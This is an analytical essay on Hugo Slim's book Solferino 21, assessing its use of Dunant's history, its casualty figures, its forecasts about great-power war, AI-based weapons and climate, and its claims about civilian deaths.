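# Hugo Slim's Solferino 21: argument, structure and reception

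## The book, its author and the comparison with Solferino

*Solferino 21* (2022), subtitled *Warfare, Civilians and Humanitarians in the Twenty-First Century*, is a book about war and humanitarian aid by Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics at the University of Oxford. The title refers to a battle fought in northern Italy in June 1859. The wounded there moved Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman, to propose what became the Red Cross. Slim argues that war has reached a turning point comparable to the one Dunant lived through, as great powers again prepare to fight one another, weapons increasingly depend on computers, and the climate emergency worsens. He also argues that humanitarian aid has become too complicated, and too dependent on a few large Western-funded agencies, to cope with what is coming.

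Slim has worked for such agencies himself. After a theology degree at Oxford, he spent five years with Save the Children, worked for the United Nations, and then helped to run a master's course for aid workers at Oxford Brookes University, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2022). From 2015 to 2020 he ran policy and diplomacy for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based body founded in 1863 that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. He then returned to the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), where he had led research on humanitarian ethics from 2012 to 2015.

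The book is the main product of a research project that Slim led at ELAC with Nicholas Barker and Moshe Ben Hamo Yeger. According to the project's website, ELAC's *Solferino 21*, the ICRC and the National Societies of Germany, Norway and Great Britain funded the project. (National Societies are the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations of individual countries.) Slim's former employer therefore helped to pay for a book that criticises large international aid agencies, including the ICRC, and questions the ICRC's best-known principle. There is no obvious sign that the funding softened his criticism.

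Hurst, a London publisher, published the book on 27 January 2022, the date given in the University of Oxford's *Book Launch* notice. Oxford University Press distributes it in North America, according to Blackfriars' *Solferino 21* (2022). The launch took place on 22 February, two days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Slim had therefore published his warning about large wars before the largest European war since 1945 began.

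### Dunant at Castiglione

On 24 June 1859, near the village of Solferino, the armies of France and Piedmont-Sardinia defeated the Austrian army. The fighting lasted about 14 hours along a 40-kilometre front, according to ELAC's *Dunant's original humanitarian vision*, and afterwards the wounded filled dozens of churches and public buildings in the surrounding villages, where thousands of Italians volunteered to nurse them.

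The French army was badly prepared for this. At the end of the campaign, 169 tonnes of dressings went back to France in unopened crates. The troops also had new ammunition, pointed cylindrical bullets that caused far worse wounds than the old round ones. *Birth of an idea* (2013), an article on the founding of the ICRC, takes both details from nineteenth-century medical records and later histories of them.

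Dunant went to Italy on business. He chaired a milling company and hoped to plead its cause with the French emperor, Napoleon III, who was commanding his troops there. Later in life he told a British audience that concern for the wounded and the example of Florence Nightingale had drawn him to Italy, a story that the historian Alexis François discredited in 1918. His actions there are better attested. He spent five days in the main church of Castiglione delle Stiviere, a small town near the battlefield, fetching food and water, dressing wounds and writing letters for the dying. He also travelled to Cavriana to ask the French to release captured Austrian doctors to treat patients. Napoleon III released them, but Dunant's request may not have been decisive, since a French surgeon-general had made a similar one. *Birth of an idea* treats this episode as the origin of the principle that medical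 care in war should be neutral. Humanitarian neutrality means taking no side in a conflict, so as to secure access to all its victims.

Dunant published *A Memory of Solferino* in 1862. It is part memoir and part political pamphlet, and Slim (2022), in a summary of his own book for an ICRC blog, finds three proposals in it: that governments should officially recognise the wounded; that volunteers should form a relief society in each country, with international support; and that states should sign a treaty protecting the wounded and those who help them. (ELAC divides the list a little differently, counting the international relief body as a proposal of its own, and *Birth of an idea* counts only two ideas, the societies and the treaty. The substance is the same.)

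Gustave Moynier, a member of the Geneva Public Welfare Society, took up the book and set up a committee of five, including Dunant, which first met in February 1863. The committee later took the name International Committee of the Red Cross. It called a conference that October to prepare for the national relief societies, and another in 1864 that adopted the First Geneva Convention. The convention was an early foundation of modern international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which limit how wars are fought and protect people who are not fighting. Slim calls Dunant's book "one of the most successful international policy proposals in modern history", and the speed of these events alone makes it hard to disagree.

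### Three proposals and three calls

Slim ends his inquiry with three calls to action, which he offers as a counterpart to Dunant's. Each has a recognisable precedent in the earlier set, though the order differs.

Dunant's demand that governments recognise the wounded corresponds to Slim's call to support the survival of civilians. Both writers focus on people whom the institutions of their day overlook. Dunant wrote about soldiers, all of them men. Slim thinks aid agencies now concentrate so heavily on women and girls that they overlook civilian men, so he asks for support that includes men and boys and invests in what people already do to survive.

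Slim's call to put much more money into national humanitarian networks and into simpler, cheaper aid follows directly from Dunant's idea of national relief societies. Slim appeals to Dunant's authority most openly here, urging international agencies to return to his "original vision of a network of national humanitarian organizations".

Slim's remaining call has two parts. The first is to give priority to the ethics and law of AI-based weapons, whose computer systems take over some of the selecting, deciding or attacking that people did before. This parallels Dunant's convention. The second is to prepare for "big wars", Slim's term for large-scale wars between great powers. It has a loose precedent in Dunant's wish for permanent relief societies that existed before a war began.

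Slim concedes that his calls are "less punchy and specific than Dunant's". This matters more than his modest wording suggests, because nobody will be able to say in 2024, or in 2034, whether his call to "Get ready for big wars" has been met. In 1864, a government could sign the convention or refuse to, and anyone could count the relief societies. Dunant also had a kind of help that Slim cannot count on. General Dufour, one of the five committee members, had taught the young Napoleon III as an officer cadet and stayed in touch with him. *Birth of an idea* suggests that Dufour's influence probably explains why the emperor backed the scheme over the opposition of his own army and administration.

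### Contents and reception

The book opens with a long introduction on Dunant and then divides into three parts, whose page ranges the German legal scholar Kai Ambos gives in his review essay *Humanizing Warfare as a Project of Power Politics and Colonial Exclusion* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The part on warfare (pages 3 to 96) sorts wars into kinds, describes ten characteristics of war today, and discusses the "next-generation warfare" that Slim expects. The part on civilians (pages 97 to 156) covers how many people die and from what, and how civilians act on their own behalf, both online and offline. It is much shorter than the other two, although Slim places civilians at the moral centre of modern war. The part on humanitarians (pages 157 to 246) covers the history and failings of the aid system and Slim's plan for changing it.

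Duncan Green, who writes Oxfam's development blog, thinks it is also the weakest. But in *A Great Overview of the past, present and future of War*, Green (2022) calls the book "superb (if a bit uneven)" and likes the warfare part best. He suggests that Slim's steadiness in writing about violence may come partly from his family, since his father commanded the SAS and his grandfather led the British campaign in Burma in the Second World War. Green discloses that he knows Slim. The two had just had breakfast together when he wrote the review, and they were about to teach a workshop in Nairobi. The LSE Review of Books republished the piece in May 2022 as Green's *Book review* (2022), so the two versions should count as one review.

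The most searching review is *A Memory of Solferino* by Boyd van Dijk, a historian of the Geneva Conventions, published on the national security law website Just Security on 26 May 2022. Van Dijk calls the book "excellent" and "fascinating" and welcomes its doubts about neutrality, but objects to its use of history. Ten days earlier, Slim had published a warm review of van Dijk's own book, *Preparing for War*, on the same site. This doesn't make either man's praise insincere, but the circle of writers on humanitarian ethics is small, and the warmth of the reviews deserves slightly less weight as a result.

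Ambos, who covers both books together, is more reserved. He mostly accepts Slim's account of an aid system that inherited colonial attitudes, and finds him convincing on the indirect causes of death in war. But he thinks Slim understates how poorly the 1949 conventions protected civilians, and he worries that local aid groups freed from Western control might come under Chinese or Russian control instead. *Updating the Red Cross model* (Csortea, 2022), in Chatham House's magazine *The World Today*, presents the book as a starting point for thinking about the present and future of the international aid system.

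Three more reviews were favourable, at least in the lines Hurst reprints on its page for the May 2024 edition of Slim's *Solferino 21*. *Ethics & International Affairs* called the book "brilliantly written" and "provocative". *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* recommended it to anyone interested in humanitarian relief, especially those who deliver it. *The Irrawaddy*, a Burmese news magazine, called it a "compelling examination of the origin story of modern humanitarianism". Publishers select favourable lines, so these are weak evidence of an overall verdict. The page also carries endorsements from Rama Mani, Bertrand Taithe, Michael Newman and Samuel Moyn, but these are promotional recommendations, not reviews, and are not evidence of the book's accuracy.

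### How many died at Solferino

Slim compares present-day warfare with the battle of Solferino. In his summary for the ICRC, he writes that some 300,000 men fought and that "over 30,000 soldiers were killed and tens of thousands wounded". He says these figures far exceed those of any battle in the early twenty-first century and that only Mosul, where Iraqi forces fought the Islamic State group from 2016, "comes anywhere close". ELAC also puts the dead at about 30,000.

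Slim's figure for the dead is almost certainly too high. Military historians usually put the Austrian dead at 2,386 and the French and Sardinian dead at 2,313, which makes about 4,700. A higher count for the Sardinians brings the total to roughly 5,000. The two sides also had about 22,700 wounded and some 12,000 missing, most of them prisoners. Even if all the wounded had later died, the total would be about 27,400, still below Slim's figure, and he counts tens of thousands of wounded separately. Most likely, someone took "casualties", which in military usage covers the dead, the wounded and often the missing, to mean deaths. Slim's figure for the size of the armies is also somewhat high. The usual totals are between 260,000 and 270,000 men, not all of whom fought.

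The comparison still holds for the size of armies. ELAC's *Warfare today and tomorrow* puts the forces at Mosul at 94,000 on the Iraqi side and 12,000 on the other, well under half the number at Solferino. But the comparison does not hold for deaths if the true figure for Solferino is around 5,000. Seven months of fighting in Mosul could well have killed more people than that, including many civilians, whom the Solferino count leaves out. A fair comparison would have to say whether it concerns deaths in a day or deaths in a battle, and whether it counts only soldiers.

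Slim's broader claim that most wars between 2000 and 2020 were small in military terms does not depend on the comparison with Solferino, because he also compares them with the world wars, which were enormously larger. The corrected figures arguably also fit Dunant's story better, since nearly five men were wounded for every one killed and the scandal he described was mainly the neglect of the wounded.

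### Was 1859 a turning point?

More broadly, Slim uses the battle as a marker in the history of war. According to the book's introduction, which Ambos quotes, warfare at the time of Solferino "stood at a pivotal moment of technological change", as it does today. Armies were then entering the industrial age and are now moving from industrial to computerised war.

Van Dijk thinks it "highly unlikely" that the battle was a tipping point in European history. He does not argue the point at length, but there is good evidence for it. Three monarchs commanded their armies in person at Solferino, and no major battle has been fought that way since, which makes it look more like the end of an older way of fighting. Ambos describes it in passing as a "traditional, old school 19th century military confrontation".

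Slim and his publicists tend to run together two claims about Solferino. The first is that the battle itself marked the change, which is how the Blavatnik School advertised the book. Van Dijk's objection seems decisive against this claim. The second is that Dunant happened to be writing just as the weapons of industrial war were arriving, and Slim makes a reasonable case for it. The Gatling and Maxim guns came into use from the 1860s onwards, and at Omdurman in 1898 British forces killed 12,000 Sudanese soldiers in one morning and lost 47 of their own. The new bullets at Solferino also fit this claim. But Omdurman came 39 years after Solferino, and the full horror of industrial war between equals came later still. Historians can identify the 1860s as a turning point because they know what followed. Slim is trying to identify a turning point in his own time without that knowledge, and the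 parallel with Solferino cannot show whether he is right.

Van Dijk is also "not so sure" that Dunant's view of war was "non-political" or "politically agnostic", and the record of the 1860s supports his doubt. Dunant went to Italy to lobby an emperor, and the Geneva committee got its way partly through a general's friendship with the same emperor. The founders also disagreed. Some had misgivings about Dunant's religious zeal, and others wanted a more cautious organisation that would work only with the consent of the warring parties. Van Dijk thinks the more cautious approach won and still affects the ICRC.

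This objection weakens Slim's account less than it might seem to. He does not idealise Dunant. He calls *A Memory of Solferino* "an almost sacred text" among humanitarians, but he also writes of Dunant's "cultural and sexist bias", and van Dijk credits him with avoiding the usual triumphalism. If neutrality began as a political settlement, that also helps Slim's case that humanitarians should be free to depart from it.

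Slim's use of history has some force when he appeals to Dunant's original vision, but he is only half right. Dunant plainly wanted relief societies in every country, which supports Slim's argument for stronger national organisations. Slim is also willing to defend aid workers who take sides, but Dunant's views lend much less support to that position. Van Dijk points out that Dunant is famous for promoting the opposite. Slim would do better to defend partisan aid on its merits, by asking whether it reaches people whom neutral agencies cannot.

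Slim's forecast of big war depends less on the history of Solferino than his other arguments do. Whether great powers are more likely to fight each other now than they were twenty years ago depends on their rivalries, weapons and plans, and the answer would be the same if Dunant had settled his mill business with the emperor and gone home.

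## The claim that war is changing: great powers, cities, computers and climate

Slim begins his forecast with the wars already under way. According to ELAC's summary of the book, 54 of the world's 193 countries had wars in the first twenty years of the century, and most of those wars were still going on when the book appeared. In 2020 about 60 states and 100 armed groups were fighting, and many other states supported them with money, weapons or diplomacy. Slim identifies ten features of these wars, then three trends that he expects to change war: the return of big war, AI-based weapons and the climate emergency. According to the University of Oxford's launch notice, the forecast covers ten years, nearly half of which have now passed.

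### Ten features of recent war

Slim first argues that these wars were militarily small. Typically, a government with modest forces fought armed groups, while great powers backed one side or the other without fighting each other. He allows exceptions for the opening attacks on Afghanistan and Iraq and for a few city battles, such as Mosul, Fallujah and Aleppo.

Most wars took place in Muslim-majority countries. Many were civil wars that drew in foreign states, private military companies and many armed groups. The ICRC was in contact with 465 such groups in 2020. These wars lasted for decades and changed character, as Afghanistan's has since the 1970s. Great powers preferred "sub-threshold" or hybrid methods that stop short of open war, such as assassination, disinformation and election meddling. Millions of people took part through their phones. Much of the worst violence happened outside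 wars and was committed by gangs and organised criminals. Slim writes that parts of Venezuela, Honduras and El Salvador were more dangerous in 2022 than Syria or Yemen. El Salvador was a poor example, since its murder rate had been falling for years and collapsed after the mass arrests that began in March 2022.

Slim gives two reasons for the return of urban warfare. More people live in cities, so more of the ground worth holding is urban. And in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, several warring parties had aircraft and artillery to use against towns held by armed groups. Sieges and long infantry campaigns inside cities returned. Slim treats this as a feature of present wars, not as one of his three trends, so the battles for Mariupol and Bakhmut and the destruction of Gaza since 2023 continue a pattern he described but did not predict. The ICRC and the United Nations had been asking armies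 to keep heavy explosive weapons out of cities. In November 2022 more than 80 states, not including Russia or Israel, endorsed a declaration in Dublin that promised restraint.

Slim also calls recent war "hyperlegal". States have added to the laws of war almost continuously since 1864, and hundreds of military lawyers now advise on how to fight. He sees three weaknesses in this law: only specialists understand much of it, nobody reliably enforces it, and a clever party can manipulate it to its own advantage. Some rules are simple, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, but others require judgement. A commander, for example, has to decide without a formula whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

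Slim considers computerised warfare the only really new feature. Software sifts surveillance data and recommends actions to commanders as a battle unfolds. Drones scout, attack and carry supplies, alone or in swarms. The people who operate these systems often cannot understand how they work.

This accurately describes most wars between 2000 and 2020, but it was already going out of date as Slim wrote. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a 44-day war between regular armies, in which drones destroyed many Armenian tanks. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region began that November, and in 2022 the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 100,000 battle deaths in Ethiopia, more than in Ukraine. Slim expects large wars to return through rivalry between great powers, but Tigray was a very large war in a poor country and has no obvious place in his scheme.

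### Big war

The case for expecting mass armies again depends on the difference between fighting a weaker opponent and fighting an equal one. A great power can rely on aircraft, special forces and local partners against an armed group, but it loses that advantage against another great power. Each side can destroy the other's forces at a distance and replace its own losses, so both need large reserves of soldiers and weapons to keep fighting. Slim thinks the great powers understand this and are preparing for it.

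The changes Slim describes have two main consequences for humanitarians. He wants aid agencies, which have concentrated on civilians for decades, to be ready for "massive numbers of wounded combatants", the people Dunant nursed. He also warns that armies will take prisoners in ever larger numbers, a point van Dijk highlights in a review for Just Security.

Few countries could treat the wounded of such a war. Britain's largest standard field hospital has 10 intensive-care beds and 80 general beds to support a division, according to *How Would the UK's Healthcare System Cope with War?* by RUSI, a defence think tank in London. The hospital at Camp Bastion in Afghanistan had 12 intensive-care beds and 50 general beds, for a war with far fewer casualties. RUSI adds that in urban fighting soldiers and civilians will end up in each other's hospitals.

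Shurkin, however, thinks in *The future of war part 1* that a return to mass armies isn't politically or financially feasible for Western countries, and that they will have to use robots to make up for having fewer soldiers.

Slim also expects big war to spread beyond land, sea and air into three new domains. The first is outer space, which he says is already the "back office" of war on the ground, and he thinks conflict there is likely within ten years. The second is cyberspace, where an attacker can reach a whole society because power, banking and hospitals depend on connected computers. Slim calls the third personal space. For soldiers it means the body itself, equipped with implants, augmented-reality headsets and exoskeletons, or given drugs that increase stamina or reduce fear. For civilians it means attacks through their phones and data.

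Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two days after the book's launch, and the war soon became larger than any in Slim's survey. By 2025 each side had more than half a million soldiers committed to the war, along a front of over 1,000 kilometres. Western estimates from early 2026 put Russian casualties at about 1.2 million, including as many as 325,000 dead, and Ukrainian casualties at 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. In May 2025 the two sides exchanged 1,000 prisoners each in three days. The war very quickly proved Slim right about scale, the wounded and prisoners.

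The war in Ukraine is not quite the big war Slim forecast, because only one great power has sent its army to fight there at full scale. The United States and its allies have supplied weapons, money and intelligence but kept their own forces out, which is how Slim says great powers behaved in the small wars. The other wars that Marshall (2026), in *What would it take to prepare the NHS for a war?*, lists as signs of a more violent time don't fit his forecast either, because they were attacks by strong states on much weaker ones. The United States attacked Venezuela and seized its president, and then joined Israel in attacking Iran.

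James Pattison, who reviewed the book for *Ethics & International Affairs*, calls Slim's suggestion that big wars might return "somewhat" prescient. The qualifier is fair, because the Pentagon had made competition with Russia and China its main concern in 2018, and by the end of 2021 Russian troops were visibly massing on Ukraine's border. Slim deserves more credit for pointing to Russia's new security strategy and its determination to protect Russian "cultural values" against Westernisation, a detail Pattison notices. He also raised the prospect of big war with humanitarians, many of whom were still planning for the kinds of war seen in the previous twenty years. *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflicts* (2025), a post on the ICRC's own blog, has since described preparation for war between great powers as "particularly concerning".

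The evidence for Slim's claims about the new domains is more mixed. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers attacked a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, disabling tens of thousands of modems across Europe, so the war involved both space and cyberspace from the start. In December 2023, another attack cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator for days. Slim also wrote of cyberattacks that bring states and cities to a stop, but Ukraine has lost far more electricity to missiles and drones than to hackers. Nobody has fought a battle in orbit. The most common wearable technology for enhancing soldiers at the front is probably the video goggles that drone pilots use.

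### From tool to agent

Slim was thinking about AI-based weapons several years before the book. In *Practising humanity in changing conflict*, a lecture he gave in Canberra while still at the ICRC, Slim (2019) warned of a new arms race and of "non-human combatants". The Strategist's *New wars, new weapons* (2019) led its report of the lecture with that warning. At that stage he posed the central idea as a question, asking whether AI would remain "a weapon in the strict sense" or become a combatant with "ethical expertise and responsibility of its own".

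By 2022 he leaned towards the second answer, drawing on Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot*. Payne writes of earlier weapons that "they were tools, whereas AI is an agent". A rifle does nothing until somebody aims and fires it, but an autonomous weapon can take a general instruction, sense its surroundings and select an action that its user never specified. If that is a difference in kind, the laws of war have to deal with a new sort of participant. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues instead that artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles have been moving soldiers further from the people they kill for generations, and that AI speeds this up without changing "the moral structure that governs it".

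Slim groups the ethical worries about warbots under three headings. The first is judgement, where he asks how anyone can be sure that a warbot will respect the laws of war. The second is responsibility, where he asks who is liable when a weapon goes wrong. It could be the army, the manufacturer, the machine or some combination of them, which he calls "hybrid liability". The third is human authenticity, the fear that war and suffering will lose their significance if people no longer do the killing themselves.

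Slim illustrates the problem of judgement by imagining a largely autonomous warbot that has been damaged by enemy fire, is losing control and must crash into either a school or a busy supermarket. Green quotes the passage and responds, "Blimey." The example is vivid but perhaps not the best one, because the law gives a human pilot little help in the same position. Both buildings are civilian, so the pilot can only try to cause the least harm. A programmer could also instruct the machine in advance to head for open ground or to prefer the building that is empty at that hour. The programmer would then be making the choice, and the machine would look more like a tool again. The harder cases for a machine are ordinary ones, such as whether a man carrying something on a roof is a fighter, or whether one sniper justifies destroying a block of flats. These depend on the vague, contextual rules that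 Slim describes in his account of hyperlegal war.

The worry about authenticity resembles an argument that *Applying AI on the Battlefield* sets out, that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. The argument is a reply to people who expect machines to behave better than soldiers because machines don't feel fear or anger. Slim's worry is more about the killers, and the war in Ukraine complicates it because new weapons do not always distance killers from the people they kill. A pilot who steers a small drone through a camera often sees the face of the person he is about to kill, which an artillery crew almost never does.

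Slim's boldest suggestion is that AI-based weapons "may even be achieving 'functional moral autonomy'", in that they make ethical decisions on their own. On a modest reading of "functional", the machine behaves as a decent soldier would in some range of situations. For instance, a drone might break off an attack when it detects an ambulance. Engineers could build and test that. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* takes the possibility seriously but insists on human oversight. Progress in AI since 2022 has made this reading more plausible.

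On a stronger reading, the machine is a moral agent that can bear duties and blame. *AI and the future of IR*, which compares people, organisations and machines as possible moral agents, finds that machines still lack the necessary "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to examine and revise one's own reasons. Slim's evidence supports at most the modest reading, and ELAC's summary gives no example of a weapon that meets even that. His phrase "non-human combatant" comes closer to the stronger reading. This is risky by his own standards, because a commander who can describe a machine as a combatant can shift blame onto it.

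### AI in use, and the rules

*Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* (Reichberg and Syse, 2024) begins by distinguishing AI that advises commanders from AI to which commanders delegate decisions. Slim mentions advisory systems, but his examples and worries are mainly about delegation, and advisory systems have turned out to be at least as serious a concern.

In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that the army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, people made every decision, but their involvement hardly mattered. Slim's discussion is mostly about who controls the weapon, and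 asking that would not have revealed this problem.

Delegation has also advanced, but more slowly. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian, recalls a report that a drone in Libya attacked retreating fighters in 2020 without a human authorising the strike. That was before Slim's book, so it is background to his forecast, not evidence that the forecast came true. Owuamanam also notes that more than forty countries now have armed drones, up from fewer than ten in 2010. In Ukraine, software on some drones can keep tracking a target through the last stretch of flight after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. When Ukraine attacked airbases deep inside Russia in June 2025, its drones used machine learning to help select and strike their targets. But activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones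 that strike independently have appeared only in select instances.

Slim's most successful forecast was that ethics and law would be "playing catch-up", with armies using new weapons before states had agreed rules for them. In December 2021 states declined to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president asked them to conclude one by 2026. The UN General Assembly backed action by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later, but its resolutions are not binding.

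The deadline expired in November 2026 at a Geneva conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations. Decisions there need consensus, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition for the weak result. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Slim had said almost the same thing in Canberra seven years earlier.

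The two leading AI powers have made promises outside that forum. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has put that agreement in writing, so it is hard to say what either has promised.

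States sometimes agree on a law before a weapon is in wide use, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons under the same convention. But few armies had much to lose from that ban. Slim gave the better explanation in 2019, when he spoke of a "negotiations freeze" because several states wanted "to get ahead before negotiating", as they still do.

Pattison writes that the moral problems of AI and space war will be familiar to many readers of his journal. That is fair for specialists, since Slim borrows the central idea from Payne and adds little to the philosophy. But Slim was also writing for aid workers, who had probably heard much less of it.

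### Climate as a cause of war

In Canberra, Slim described the climate as an extra burden on people already at war. He spoke of a "double vulnerability" in countries such as Mali, Somalia and Afghanistan, where families who might survive either a conflict or a drought could not survive both. The book suggests that climate extremes may be changing from a condition in which wars are fought into a cause of war.

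Slim argues that climate change will alter the value of territory. As some farmland dries out, some coasts flood and the world buys less oil, places that armies once fought over will lose their importance. Others, such as the Arctic, will become more important, and states will compete for them. States may also fight over measures to cope with climate change, when one country hoards water or tries to alter the weather at a neighbour's expense.

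Research on climate and conflict gives this only limited support. In a 2019 study in *Nature*, Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned eleven experts, whose best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. The experts thought poverty and weak states mattered more, though they expected the influence of climate to grow as the world warms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also judged the influence relatively weak in its report of February 2022. Most of this research concerns violence inside countries, so it doesn't directly test Slim's idea of states fighting over adaptation, and there are very few cases of such fighting to study.

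No major war since 2022 has had climate as its main cause. A massacre of tourists in Kashmir triggered the air strikes that India and Pakistan exchanged in 2025. India had suspended the two countries' water-sharing treaty shortly before the strikes, in April, which resembles the kind of case Slim had in mind, but it was using water to apply pressure in a much older quarrel. Armies have not left the oil regions either, as the attacks on Venezuela and Iran show. Slim expected the climate crisis to transform military forces within ten years, partly by forcing them to move bases and cut emissions, but in March 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that his department does not do "climate change crap".

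Slim described climate wars as increasingly likely but gave no date, so none of this refutes him. But the evidence for the double vulnerability he described in 2019 is much stronger than the evidence for climate wars, and aid agencies can plan for that vulnerability whether or not climate change ever causes a war.

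## The claim that civilians suffer differently and survive by their own efforts

Slim's most contested claim about civilians is that this century's wars have killed few of them compared with those of the last century. ELAC's *Civilian experience of war*, a summary of this part of the book, describes the number of violent civilian deaths as "strikingly low" and makes the same claim about deaths from hunger and disease. It attributes the low numbers to the wars' small military scale and the enormous growth in humanitarian aid. Most people in a country at war lose homes and income, and many never see a battle.

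Slim thinks aid agencies give the opposite impression, partly because they need to raise money. They often claim that civilians are suffering "more than ever", which Slim flatly denies. He also objects that they dwell on civilian deaths in wars where most of the dead were fighters. He relies on Brown University's Costs of War project, whose figures show that violence killed far more combatants than civilians in Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, though not in Iraq.

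### Hamburg and the casualties of 2020

To show how much has changed, Slim contrasts an estimated total of 18,747 civilian casualties from explosive weapons in urban areas worldwide in 2020 with 45,000 people killed in one night of bombing over Hamburg in 1943.

The first number, 18,747, comes from the *Explosive Violence Monitor 2020* by Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a British charity that compiles casualty figures from English-language news. It covers both deaths and injuries, and includes combatants and people in open country. Only 11,056 were civilians, about 9,800 of them in populated areas, and most of these civilians probably survived. In 2021, a year with almost the same number of civilian casualties, 3,376 civilians died, according to AOAV's *Explosive Violence Monitor 2021* (2024). A comparable figure for 2020 would therefore be a few thousand recorded deaths, so Slim's mistake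 weakened his case. His figure for Hamburg is probably too high as well. Historians now tend to put the dead at 35,000 to 40,000 over more than a week of raids, although most died in a single firestorm.

The choice of year is a bigger problem, because Slim was comparing one of the worst air raids in history with an unusually quiet year. AOAV's *Explosive Violence Monitor 2019* (2020) had counted 29,485 deaths and injuries the year before. Airwars' *Annual report for 2020* found that locally reported civilian deaths from explosive weapons in the conflicts it tracks fell by two thirds in 2020, and suggested that the pandemic had reduced the fighting.

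A less selective comparison still shows that Slim was right about violent deaths at the time he wrote. The Second World War killed tens of millions of civilians in six years. In *Organized violence, 1989–2019*, Pettersson and Öberg (2020) counted almost 75,600 deaths worldwide in 2019, including soldiers, the lowest total since 2011.

### Indirect deaths and famine

War causes direct deaths through bombs and bullets, and indirect deaths by destroying the things that keep people alive, such as harvests, clinics and clean water. Researchers usually estimate the two together as "excess" deaths, which are the number of people who died in a period minus the number who would have died in peacetime.

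Slim cites an estimate by Paul Wise, a professor who has reviewed several recent wars, that indirect deaths are typically double the violent ones. Slim's example is South Sudan, for which he gives 383,000 deaths from the war between December 2013 and April 2018, 190,000 of them violent. That leaves 193,000 indirect deaths, roughly one for each violent death, whereas Wise's ratio would give 380,000. Slim or his summariser seems to have confused indirect deaths with total deaths, which are about double the violent ones. The underlying study, described in *War in South Sudan* from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated 1,177,600 deaths from all causes, against 794,600 expected without the war. It left out refugees abroad.

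Research on the war in Tigray suggests there may be no general ratio of indirect to violent deaths. Nyssen (2023), in *Guide to the number of deaths in the Tigray war*, put civilian deaths at about 518,000 and attributed 60 per cent of them to famine, 30 per cent to the collapse of health care and 10 per cent to killing, or nine indirect deaths for every violent one. Within months his team at Ghent University cut the total to between 162,000 and 378,000, in an update published by Plaut (2023), because hunger projections like theirs had proved far too high elsewhere.

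McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, asked 791 Tigrayans living abroad about their relatives and reached nearly the opposite result about what killed most people in the same war. Of the wartime deaths respondents reported, 72 per cent were from violence and 21 per cent from starvation or disease. The survey probably missed many small children, who are especially vulnerable to hunger, since respondents reported implausibly few child deaths even before the war.

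A study of Khartoum doesn't fit the rule either. It found that more than 60,000 people died in the state in the first 14 months of Sudan's war, 26,000 of them from violence, according to Al Jazeera's *Sudan war death toll much higher than previously recorded, new study finds*. Even if the war caused all the other deaths, there would be only about 1.3 indirect deaths for each violent one.

Ambos, in Verfassungsblog, was convinced by Slim's argument that indirect causes matter much more than direct ones. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that anyone who counts only violent deaths will miss many others and can't estimate them by applying a multiplier. Slim's claim that indirect deaths have been low is therefore much harder to check than his claim about violence. For example, the International Rescue Committee estimated 5.4 million excess deaths in Congo between 1998 and 2007, but other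 researchers think that figure is far too high, and the dispute is unresolved.

Slim counts one major wartime famine in the first twenty years of the century, in Somalia in 2011, which killed about 244,000 people. (His ICRC summary omits the word "major", which makes the claim inaccurate, because the UN also declared famine in part of South Sudan in 2017.) *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026), a report by the UN secretary-general, states that experts confirmed famines in Sudan and Gaza in 2025, the first time in two decades that two had occurred in the same year. Experts confirm a famine when hunger in a particular area passes set thresholds, so neither finding implies a death toll like Somalia's. But according to the report, siege tactics and the use of food as a weapon made both famines worse. Slim had partly credited the low death tolls to wider respect for humanitarian norms,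 and that explanation has failed in Sudan and Gaza.

### The death-displacement ratio

Slim uses the death-displacement ratio to show what war is like for most civilians. It compares violent deaths in a conflict with the number of people driven from their homes. His figures for Yemen are 12,000 civilian deaths by 2020 and 4 million displaced people, a ratio of 1 to 333. The ratio is 1 to 160 for northeast Nigeria (18,106 deaths and 2.9 million displaced) and 1 to 265 for Mozambique (3,100 deaths and 820,000 displaced). The arithmetic is correct and the basic point is sound. If hundreds of people lose their homes for each civilian killed, agencies should expect most of the people they meet to need shelter and an income.

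However, the ratios compare all deaths since each war began (2009 in Nigeria's case) with the number of people away from home at one moment. The displacement figures leave out anyone who has gone back or crossed a border, so a cumulative count of displaced people would make the ratios even more lopsided.

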